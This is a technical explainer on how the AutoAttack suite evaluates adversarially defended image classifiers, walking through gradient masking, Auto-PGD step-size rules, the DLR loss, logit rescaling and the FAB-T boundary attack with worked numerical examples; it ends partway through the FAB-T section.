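# Reading AutoAttack results attack by attack: APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB-T and Square on defended image classifiers

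## What AutoAttack measures, and what gradient masking is

An image classifier takes a picture, returns one score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. These raw scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. Classifiers that do very well on ordinary photographs tend to fail on deliberately altered ones, even when the change is too slight for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences against this, and other researchers have broken a good many of them.

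AutoAttack is a program for checking such defences. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combining four attacks and fixing all their settings in advance. People usually quote its output as a single percentage, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after all four attacks. It is still widely used. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for this kind of robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to the fixed settings, the automatic convergence checks and the mix of attacks.

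### Adversarial examples and threat models

Suppose a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class c. A second image z is an adversarial example for x if it is a valid image within distance ε of x and the classifier assigns it to a class other than c. The threat model is the set of all valid images within that distance, from which the attacker may choose. A robustness figure means little unless the threat model is stated.

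Most work measures the distance in one of two ways. Under the L-infinity norm, no colour value may change by more than ε. With ε = 8/255, each value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may go up or down by at most 8, in every pixel at once. The L2 norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest barely change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) uses 8/255 (L-infinity) and 0.5 (L2) for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 (L-infinity) for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Researchers keep these limits small so that the correct label should stay the same everywhere inside the threat model. Resistance to such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in any wider sense.

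### Why every attack gives only an upper bound

Ideally, we would know the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change the threat model allows. Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is NP-hard for these norms even with a single-layer network, so nobody does it for networks of practical size. Evaluators usually run an attack, which is a search for an adversarial example, on each test image instead. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the search finds none. The term spread with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that it meant accuracy under one particular attack.

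If an attack finds an adversarial example, the classifier is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the altered image. If the attack finds none, one may still exist that the search missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the lower of two figures for the same model is the more accurate one. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its attacks breaks it, so adding an attack can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it.

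*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry from the defender's side: a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because a single working attack refutes the defence. Certification methods try to show this by proving, for some images, that no adversarial example exists. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, though often a very loose one, especially if the network wasn't trained with certification in mind. If it was, the lower bound can come close to AutoAttack's upper bound. For one network on MNIST (handwritten digits, ε = 0.3), Croce and Hein list a certified lower bound of 93.32% and an AutoAttack figure of 93.96%, so the true value lies within a gap of 0.64 points. Most models that people test with AutoAttack have no useful lower bound.

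### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The most common attack before AutoAttack, and the basis of half of it, is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The gradient ∇L with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. In the L-infinity case each step of PGD is

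$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})\big).$$

The attack starts from the original image or a random point near it, computes the gradient of the loss, keeps only its sign for each colour value, and moves every value by the step size η in that direction. The projection P then brings back any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range. The method is called projected gradient descent even though its steps aim to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step from the original image with η = ε.

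All this assumes that the gradient at the current point is a fair guide to where the loss is high. Mądry and colleagues had evidence that it often is. For each of several images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points allowed by the threat model and found many distinct maxima with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find maxima with much higher loss.

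The same group used PGD to train networks. Ordinary training picks the weights that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the threat model:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here θ is the weights, y the correct label and δ the perturbation. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly, so training runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights on each batch of images, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. This is slow because every batch needs a whole attack. This defence has also held up best, and the most robust models in Croce and Hein's comparison are variations on it.

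### Gradient masking

PGD can fail to find adversarial examples even when a model has many of them. Athalye and colleagues, using a phrase from earlier work, say that a defence masks gradients if it "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples. The model's high robust accuracy then results from the failed search. Athalye and colleagues reserve the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They sort the causes into three kinds and demonstrate each on defences from ICLR 2018.

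Some defences contain a step that is discontinuous or has no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. A small change to a pixel usually crosses no threshold, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Combined with adversarial training, thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against its designers' own attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30% by keeping the encoding in the forward pass but using a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Adversarial training alone reached about 50% in the same test, so adding the encoding had reduced robustness.

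Randomness is another cause of gradient masking. Stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random every time the network runs, so the gradient from one run doesn't reliably predict the gradient from the next. The original evaluation used only a single gradient step. A later attack that combined the gradients of ten runs at each step and fixed a numerical instability reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255).

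Gradients can also vanish or explode in a very long computation. PixelDefend cleans each picture with a generative model before classifying it, and its designers thought this made an attack through the whole pipeline impractical. They claimed 46% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9% by approximating the gradient. Seven of the nine defences in the study relied on one of these effects, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partially.

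A gradient can also vanish through rounding. When a network is so confident that the probability of the correct class rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to step in. Croce and Hein show that dividing all logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, can be enough to make PGD work again on such a model.

RobustBench does not admit classifiers that have zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the prediction step. These exclusions match the three causes of gradient masking fairly closely. They remove defences that are likely to mask gradients by construction, but they do not address masking that arises during training.

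### How adversarial training can mask gradients by accident

Athalye and colleagues examined the adversarial training of Mądry's group and concluded that it does not obfuscate gradients, because their attacks succeeded on some images but could not push the accuracy below what the group had claimed. This conclusion does not extend to every method called adversarial training. The procedure rewards low loss on the images that the training attack produces, which can happen either because the network becomes robust or because its loss surface changes so that the training attack produces harmless images.

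*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training against a single-step attack can end in the second state. It compared the perturbation from one gradient step with the perturbation from many on ImageNet classifiers. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for one trained against a single-step attack. The adversarially trained network's gradients pointed in unhelpful directions because the loss curved sharply around each image. They were still larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), so a large gradient norm does not rule out masking.

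The change can be abrupt. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 against FGSM and tested it during training with ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training images), while the network still resisted FGSM. In a run with finer checkpoints, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80% across the collapse. Robust accuracy under three-step PGD climbed to 86% as accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed, so someone monitoring training with the weaker test would have mistaken the collapse for progress.

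Gradient masking is best documented in single-step training, but it may also occur with other methods. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that Li and colleagues found it even in TRADES, a well-established method that normally trains against a multi-step attack, under particular combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight on its robustness term. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an adversarially trained model has usable gradients.

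### Why Croce and Hein combined four attacks

By 2020, the designers of a new defence typically evaluated it themselves with PGD, and many of these evaluations overestimated robustness. Croce and Hein attributed this to the fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss and reliance on one kind of attack. The best step size differs from model to model, and with a poor choice the loss levels off after a few iterations, so a thousand iterations may achieve little more than fifty. The cross-entropy loss fails on overconfident networks in the way described above. When an evaluation uses only PGD and weaker related attacks, whatever defeats one of them also defeats the others.

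Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that differ in method and need no tuning. They ran it on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 with L-infinity training and 6 with L2, and compared the results with the published figures. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy in all but one case. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. In the exception, the published figure was 0.03 points lower and came from an evaluation that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of PGD. Some papers had used only part of the test set, so differences of a fraction of a point mean little, but sampling cannot account for a drop of 30 points. Croce and Hein present the suite as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

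The four attacks are these:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that adjusts itself as the search proceeds.
- APGD-T runs the same search on the DLR loss (Difference of Logits Ratio), which does not depend on the scale of the logits, and aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that carries the image into a chosen wrong class, and succeeds if that change fits within ε.
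- Square Attack uses no gradients: it changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the classifier's scores closer to an error.

A breakdown reports the robust accuracy for each attack beside the combined figure. This is the one that Croce and Hein obtained for the public CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 8/255, in percent, with each attack run alone on the whole test set:

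| Unaltered images | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack | All four combined | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |

The test set has 10,000 images, so 0.01 percentage points is one image. APGD-T, the strongest attack here, left 4,428 images correctly classified. The four attacks together left 4,404, so APGD-T failed on 24 images that at least one of the others got the network to misclassify. Accuracy under Square Attack alone is about nine points higher than under all four combined. APGD-CE and FAB-T give the same accuracy, but they didn't necessarily fail on the same images.

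## How APGD-CE and APGD-T follow the gradient

APGD-CE and APGD-T both use the Auto-PGD search procedure. APGD-CE runs it once per image on the cross-entropy loss, and APGD-T runs it up to nine times per image on a version of the DLR loss.

Auto-PGD is projected gradient descent (PGD) with an automatic step size. Croce and Hein made the step size depend on how many iterations the user allows and whether the loss is still rising, neither of which affects the step size in ordinary PGD. The number of iterations is the only setting the user has to choose, and AutoAttack fixes it at 100.

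### One iteration

Each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes it with the previous move. Under the L-infinity norm, with loss L, step size η and projection P back into the threat model, the update is

$$z^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)}\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})\big),$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + (1-\alpha)(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big),$$

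with α = 0.75. The image moves three quarters of the way to the point z that plain PGD would have chosen, and then adds a quarter of its last move. This second part is the momentum term. The very first iteration has no earlier move to draw on, so it takes the plain step. Under the L2 norm the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign.

The search starts with a step size of η = 2ε, the full width of the interval in which each colour value may lie, so a plain step sends every value with a nonzero gradient to one end of its interval, wherever it was before. Momentum reduces these jumps. For example, with ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, a colour value that starts at its original level moves to +8 relative to that level in the first iteration if the gradient points up. If the gradient then points down, plain PGD would send it to −8, while Auto-PGD puts it at 8 + 0.75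 × (−16) + 0.25 × 8 = −2.

### When the step size shrinks

Large steps let the search sample distant parts of the threat model, and small steps let it climb the nearest peak. Auto-PGD moves from one to the other by halving the step size, and it considers this only at certain iterations, the checkpoints. They divide a budget of N iterations into periods. If d_i is the share of the budget that period i takes, the checkpoint at the end of period j falls at iteration

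$$w_j = \Big\lceil N \sum_{i=1}^{j} d_i \Big\rceil, \quad \text{where } d_1 = 0.22 \text{ and } d_{i+1} = \max\{0.06,\; d_i - 0.03\}.$$

The opening period takes 22% of the budget. Each later period is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. With N = 100 the periods last 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 iterations, which puts the checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each of them the algorithm halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

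- **Too few successful steps:** fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At iteration 22, this means 16 or fewer out of 22.
- **No new best:** the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

The "no new best" condition is meant to detect searches that cycle. Such a search can raise the loss on three steps and lose all of that gain on the fourth, so it would pass a test that only counts successful steps. The clause about the last checkpoint gives a newly halved step size one full period before this condition can halve it again.

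Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far, because a search with smaller steps should start from the best point found. If the search fails at every checkpoint, the final step is ε/128. For ε = 8/255, the step shrinks from 16 levels on the 0–255 scale to 1/16 of a level.

Some details appear only in code. Torchattacks, a public library with its own version of Auto-PGD, keeps a separate step size for each image, so it can take small steps on one image in a batch while still taking large steps on another. It starts from a random point in the threat model. It counts an image as broken if the classifier gets it wrong at any iteration, even if the classifier gets later, higher-loss versions right. It runs 10 iterations by default, compared with AutoAttack's 100. At 10 iterations, its rounding puts the first checkpoint at iteration 2 and another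 at every iteration after that, which leaves almost no exploration. An "APGD" figure from these defaults is therefore not comparable with one from AutoAttack.

### Does it beat ordinary PGD?

Croce and Hein compared PGD with momentum and Auto-PGD on robust networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, some from Mądry's group and some trained with TRADES. On 1,000 test images, they ran PGD for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, and Auto-PGD with budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. Auto-PGD reached a higher cross-entropy loss at every budget and nearly always a lower robust accuracy. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, because the exploration phase grows with the budget. The PGD runs levelled off early at every step size.

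Croce and Hein also ran a wider test on 43 models with L-infinity training. They ran PGD with and without momentum, each at step sizes ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, and gave every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. For each model, they compared Auto-PGD with the best of these six PGD versions, which a real evaluator could identify only after running all six. Auto-PGD still gave a lower robust accuracy on 32 of the 43 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 with the DLR loss.

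On average, Auto-PGD is modestly stronger than the most successful single version of PGD (momentum, step size ε/4). It lowered mean robust accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR, compared with 54.84% and 50.47% for PGD. The larger benefit is that users don't have to choose a step size, since the best one varies between networks. With cross-entropy and no momentum, PGD reduced the robust accuracy of a network by Mustafa and colleagues to 17.04% at step size ε/10 and 4.39% at 2ε. On a network by Chan and colleagues, the smaller step worked better, giving 1.89% at ε/10 and 9.67% at 2ε. Auto-PGD came close to the better figure on both networks (4.48% and 1.90%).

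Auto-PGD was weaker than PGD mainly on models where PGD works best with the extreme step size of 2ε. On a network by Zhang and Xu, for instance, PGD at 2ε reduced robust accuracy to 62.52%, while Auto-PGD reduced it only to 69.36%. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss surface so much that following the gradient closely makes the attack weaker, and that PGD with huge steps succeeds as a kind of informed random search. Auto-PGD starts with the same huge steps but reduces the step size when they fail to raise the loss, which probably weakens the attack on such a surface.

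### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

No step-size rule can help if the gradient is zero, and with the cross-entropy loss this can happen to a perfectly smooth network. Write z_i for the logits, p_i for the softmax probabilities and y for the correct class. The loss is −log p_y, and its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{CE}} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla z_i = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\, \nabla (z_i - z_y).$$

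The last form follows because the probabilities add up to one. Each term raises one wrong class relative to the correct class, weighted by the probability the network assigns to that wrong class. When the network assigns the correct class a probability close to one, all these weights are close to zero.

In exact arithmetic this would do no harm, because the L-infinity attack uses only the sign of the gradient. But networks normally compute in single precision, with 32 bits per number. Once the correct logit leads by about 17, p_y rounds to 1 and the factor p_y − 1 becomes zero, so the attack still raises the wrong logits but no longer lowers the correct one. Once the lead passes about 103, the wrong classes' probabilities also round to zero. The whole gradient is then exactly zero, and the image doesn't move. On hardware that rounds the very smallest numbers to zero, this happens at a lead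 of about 87.

Suppose a network with four classes gives the logits 12, 10, 4 and 2, with the correct class first. Multiplying all logits by 10 or 100 changes no prediction on any image. The table shows what happens to the factors in front of ∇z for the correct class and for the runner-up:

| Logits | Probability of the correct class | Factor for the correct class | Factor for the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
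| 12, 10, 4, 2 | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0.119 |
| 120, 100, 40, 20 | stored as 1 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1200, 1000, 400, 200 | stored as 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the runner-up's true probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below anything that single precision can hold.

Undefended networks can also reach this state. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies small classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one of them, a ResNet-20 trained only on clear-cut bubbles, the gradient was all zeros on PGD's first step for every one of 1,000 test bubbles. In one example, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, and the probability of the wrong class underflowed to zero. A similar-looking mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still produced a usable gradient.

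Switching to Auto-PGD (APGD) did not fix the attack. On a ResNet-20 trained on more varied data, APGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 16.8% for ε = 4/255, 30.4% for 8/255 and 64.7% for 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because every image allowed at a smaller ε is also allowed at a larger one. When *Busting the Paper Ballot* replaced cross-entropy with a simplified DLR loss, APGD reduced accuracy to 0% at all three values.

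### Dividing the logits by a constant

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy loss at ε = 0.031, using 1,000 test images, and divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 before computing the loss. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack barely reduced accuracy. Dividing the logits by a larger factor restored the gradient, and PGD then gave a much lower robust accuracy.

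In the full comparison of PGD versions, all six versions of PGD with cross-entropy reduced this network's accuracy from 81.30% on unaltered images to 78.94%, as did Auto-PGD with five restarts. The step size made no difference because the gradient it multiplied was almost zero. With AutoAttack's settings, accuracy was 79.67% under APGD-CE and 41.16% under APGD-T.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, returned to the same network with a scale that adapts during the attack. Before each iteration they multiply the logits by c = t/Δ, where Δ is the current gap between the two largest logits, so the gap becomes t. They choose t to make the main part of the gradient as large as possible. While the network still classifies the image correctly, that part is proportional to c(1 − p), where p is the probability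 of the correct class after rescaling. This product is small if c is too small, and also if c is too large, because 1 − p then approaches 0. With two classes the best value of t is about 1.28.

After 100 iterations of PGD with momentum and a gradually decreasing step size, this network kept 79.12% accuracy under ordinary cross-entropy and 40.12% under the rescaled version. The second figure is close to the 39.77% that Yu and colleagues quote from RobustBench for the full AutoAttack. Cross-entropy therefore works well as an attack loss for this network once the logits have a sensible scale.

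Yu and colleagues also obtained smaller gains on models whose gradients do not vanish. For a TRADES network, rescaling reduced robust accuracy from 55.21% to 53.27%. They attribute such gains to floating-point error too, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Rescaling the logits also changes how the gradient weights the wrong classes, which changes the search direction even in exact arithmetic. Rounding is therefore the obvious explanation for the Atzmon network but only one of at least two possible explanations for the other models.

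### The DLR loss

Croce and Hein wanted a loss that depends only on what the classifier's decision depends on. Adding a constant to all logits, or multiplying them by a positive constant, leaves the predicted class unchanged, so it should leave the loss unchanged as well. Cross-entropy passes the test for adding and fails it for multiplying. The Difference of Logits Ratio passes both:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}, \quad r = \max_{i\neq y} z_i.$$

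Here r is the logit of the strongest wrong class, z_{(1)} the largest logit and z_{(3)} the third largest. The numerator is the negative of the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class. Because the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits, adding a constant to every logit changes neither, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant scales both equally, so the loss stays the same. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong, and it lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image.

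For the logits 12, 10, 4 and 2, the DLR loss is (10 − 12)/(12 − 4) = −0.25. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/800, which is also −0.25. The DLR gradient with respect to the image doesn't change either, but the cross-entropy gradient becomes exactly zero.

The denominator cancels the scale and also makes the gradient depend on the third class. At logits of 12, 10 and 4, the derivative of the loss is 0.125 for the runner-up, −0.094 for the correct class and −0.031 for the third class. The search therefore raises the runner-up, lowers the correct class and slightly lowers the third class. Croce and Hein say the denominator is meant to bias the search towards changing the decision, since the loss is highest where the two leading logits are nearly level and the third is well below them.

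Without its denominator, the DLR loss is the older Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss. The CW gradient doesn't fade as confidence grows, but its size depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle still mask it. In practice the two losses perform similarly, though across the models and PGD variants in Croce and Hein's comparison, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. Surprisingly, one of the cases that favour CW is the Atzmon network, where Yu and colleagues obtained 40.07% with CW and 45.10% with DLR, so a loss that is immune to scaling can still guide a single search less well than a simpler one.

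The DLR loss needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-largest logit. The ballot classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* have only two classes, so the study dropped the denominator and in effect used the CW loss.

### What naming a target adds

APGD-T uses a targeted form of the loss. For a chosen wrong class t it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12 (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}.$$

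The numerator now compares only the correct class with the target. The denominator also has to change, because if the target were the third-ranked class, the numerator would be exactly minus the old denominator. The loss would then be −1 at every nearby point, and its gradient would be zero. Averaging the third and fourth logits prevents this. In the example, the new denominator is 12 − (4 + 2)/2 = 9, and the loss is −0.22 with the runner-up as target, −0.89 with the third class and −1.11 with the fourth. The formula needs at least four classes, so APGD-T in this form cannot run on a task with two or three.

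An untargeted search follows whichever wrong class currently scores highest. This works if that class can overtake the correct one within ε. But its score may stall just below the correct class's, while a class that started much lower could have overtaken the correct one. The untargeted search is unlikely to switch to that class, because doing so would mean letting the current leader's score fall. APGD-T also targets lower-scoring classes directly.

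In the Torchattacks code, APGD-T ranks the wrong classes by their logits on the unaltered image and runs a full Auto-PGD search towards the highest-ranked one. It then moves down the list, attacking only images that the model still classifies correctly. Any misclassification counts as a success, even into a class other than the target. AutoAttack uses nine targets with 100 iterations each, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 999 on ImageNet.

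Croce and Hein compared untargeted and targeted APGD on the DLR loss. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 models, by 0.44 to 12.48 points. The median difference over all 36 is about 2.5 points. On MNIST, the untargeted version did better on six of nine models, by up to 1.41 points, the targeted version did better on two, and they tied at 0% on one. Croce and Hein kept the targeted version for MNIST too, because Square Attack is stronger than either one there.

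The comparison isn't quite even, because the untargeted attack had five restarts (500 iterations in total) and the targeted attack had nine targets (900 iterations). The imbalance is larger inside AutoAttack, where APGD-CE runs only once, for 100 iterations. Part of the difference between the APGD-CE and APGD-T results in a breakdown therefore comes from the difference in computation.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, measured both accuracy and running time on recent robust networks. They also tested a hybrid that runs only one untargeted search. For its first few steps it pushes each image away from the tenth-ranked class, and then it continues with the ordinary untargeted DLR loss. For a CIFAR-10 network with 92.44% accuracy on unaltered images, at ε = 8/255, they obtained:

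| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 70.28 | 272 |
| APGD with untargeted DLR | 68.23 | 276 |
| Hybrid untargeted search | 67.44 | 275 |
| APGD-T | 67.29 | 1,938 |

APGD-T took seven times as long as a single search, not nine times, because its later searches skip the images already broken. Over all twelve networks in the study, untargeted DLR came within 0.23 to 2.19 points of APGD-T, and the hybrid within 0.01 to 0.70. Much of the benefit of nine targets on these networks seems to come from getting the search out of a poor starting direction, which a better opening can do with less computation. But Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested only networks known to be robust, and the nine separate attempts may help more on a model with masked gradients.

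### Where the two attacks fail

APGD-CE fails when the logits are so far apart that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. APGD-T does not have this weakness. If robust accuracy is much higher under APGD-CE than under APGD-T, the logit scale may therefore be extreme. Dividing the logits by a constant is a quick way to check.

Cross-entropy is still useful alongside DLR for attacking defences with a random component. DLR rewards a narrow misclassification almost as soon as it occurs, but a randomised defence may classify the same image correctly on the next run. Cross-entropy keeps pushing down the probability of the correct class. Croce and Hein ran untargeted APGD with both losses in nine evaluations of randomised defences, and cross-entropy gave the lower robust accuracy in all nine, for example 7.19% against 12.63% with DLR on one network.

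The gradient of either loss is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients ∇z_i. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR fixes the weights in this sum but doesn't change the ∇z_i. If the ∇z_i are misleading, both attacks follow misleading gradients, so close agreement between their results doesn't show that the model is robust.

Croce and Hein found such a case in a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues. Its k-winners-take-all activation function keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which values are kept, which makes the logits jump, and the gradient does not reflect these jumps. Xiao and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. APGD-CE reduced this to 39.99% and APGD-T to 32.34%. This was the only one of the 36 models above on which untargeted DLR with five restarts did better than the nine targets, though only slightly,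 at 31.27%. Square Attack, which never computes a gradient, reduced robust accuracy to 20.44% with its usual settings, and to 8.0% with 10,000 queries and ten restarts on a sample of 500 images.

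## How FAB-T looks for the nearest decision boundary

APGD-CE and APGD-T look for the highest loss inside a fixed distance ε. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) has no loss to maximise and does not confine its search to ε. It looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the classifier wrong:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_{l\neq y} z_l(x+\delta) \ge z_y(x+\delta),$$

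where x + δ must be a valid image. The evaluator then compares the size of δ with ε. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, introduced the method. AutoAttack uses its targeted version, FAB-T, which approaches one wrong class at a time.

Like the other attacks, FAB gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. But a single run gives a robust accuracy for every ε, calculated as the share of images whose smallest known perturbation is larger than ε. PGD has to start again for each new ε. When APGD attacked the ballot classifiers, robust accuracy rose with ε, which cannot happen when it is calculated from one FAB run. AutoAttack keeps only the perturbations that fit within the chosen ε, so anyone who wants the distances has to run FAB separately.

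### The distance to a flat boundary

FAB-T works with the difference z_t − z_y between the logits of the target class and the correct class. This difference is negative while the correct class leads and zero on the decision boundary between the two. Around the current image, FAB-T replaces the difference with its linear approximation, which turns the boundary into a hyperplane, a flat surface. Networks built from ReLU units are piecewise linear, so for them the approximation is exact in some region around the image. Under the L-infinity norm, the distance from the image to the hyperplane is

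$$d = \frac{|z_t - z_y|}{\|\nabla (z_t - z_y)\|_1}.$$

The denominator is the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If every colour value moves by d in the direction that favours the target, the linear approximation changes by d times this sum, which is just enough to close the gap. Under the L2 norm, the denominator is the gradient's Euclidean length.

Suppose the correct class leads by 0.6, colour values run from 0 to 1, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314. If the gradient's L1 norm is 24, the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.6/24 = 0.025, which is within ε. If the norm is 15, the estimate is 0.04, which is outside ε. These estimates don't show whether the image is robust, because the true boundary may curve and a colour value already at 0 or 1 may not be able to move in the direction needed. FAB-T counts an image as broken only when the classifier misclassifies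 an altered version within ε.

Multiplying all logits by 1,000 raises the lead from 0.6 to 600 and the norm from 24 to 24,000, so the distance is still 0.025. At a lead of 600, the cross-entropy gradient would be exactly zero in single precision. FAB-T avoids this problem because it never computes a softmax, whose tiny probabilities would round to zero. Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all logits by a positive constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change the image FAB returns. Neither change moves the hyperplane, and the rest of the algorithm depends only on the hyperplane's position and on ratios of logit differences.

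### One iteration

The search starts at the original image x. In each iteration, FAB-T takes these steps:

1. Compute the logit difference and its gradient at the current image x^(k), which together define the hyperplane.
2. Find the valid image on the hyperplane that is closest to x^(k), and call the move towards it δ. Where a colour value reaches the end of its range, the others have to move further to make up for it. If no valid image lies on the hyperplane, head for the corner of the pixel range that comes closest to it.
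3. Find the point on the same hyperplane that is closest to the original image, and call the move from the original to this point δ_orig.
4. Combine the two moves, going slightly past the hyperplane.
5. If the classifier gets the new image wrong, record it if it is the closest one so far, then go a tenth of the way back to the original.

The combination in step 4 is

$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}\big((1-\alpha)(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\delta) + \alpha\,(x + \eta\,\delta_{\mathrm{orig}})\big), \quad \alpha = \min\Big\{\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|\delta\| + \|\delta_{\mathrm{orig}}\|},\, 0.1\Big\},$$

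where clip cuts every value back to the valid range. With η = 1.05, each move overshoots by 5%, which in practice helps the search across a boundary that is not quite flat.

Without step 3, FAB-T would resemble DeepFool, an older attack that reaches the boundary quickly but has no mechanism for staying near the original image. The second projection pulls the search toward the original. Its weight α never exceeds 0.1 because the hyperplane is an approximation made at the current image and may be poor at the original. The weight also shrinks as the search gets close to the boundary, where a small correction is enough.

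Consider an image with only two colour values, both 0.5, and a logit difference that is exactly linear, with gradient (6, 4). At the original the difference is −0.28, so the boundary is 0.28/10 = 0.028 away. Suppose the search has reached (0.52, 0.50), where the difference is −0.16 and the boundary is 0.016 away. The shortest move from there adds 0.016 to each value and ends at (0.536, 0.516), which is 0.036 from the original and outside the 8/255 limit. FAB-T averages the end points of this move and the shortest move from the original, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and overshoots slightly. The result is still 0.036 from the original, but the perturbation is spread more evenly over the two values. This point is across the boundary, so the attack records it and goes back a tenth of the way to the original. The next four iterations cross the boundary at distances of 0.034, 0.033, 0.032 and just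 under 0.032 from the original, and the sixth crosses at 0.0310, within the limit. An attack that stopped at its first success would have missed this adversarial example.

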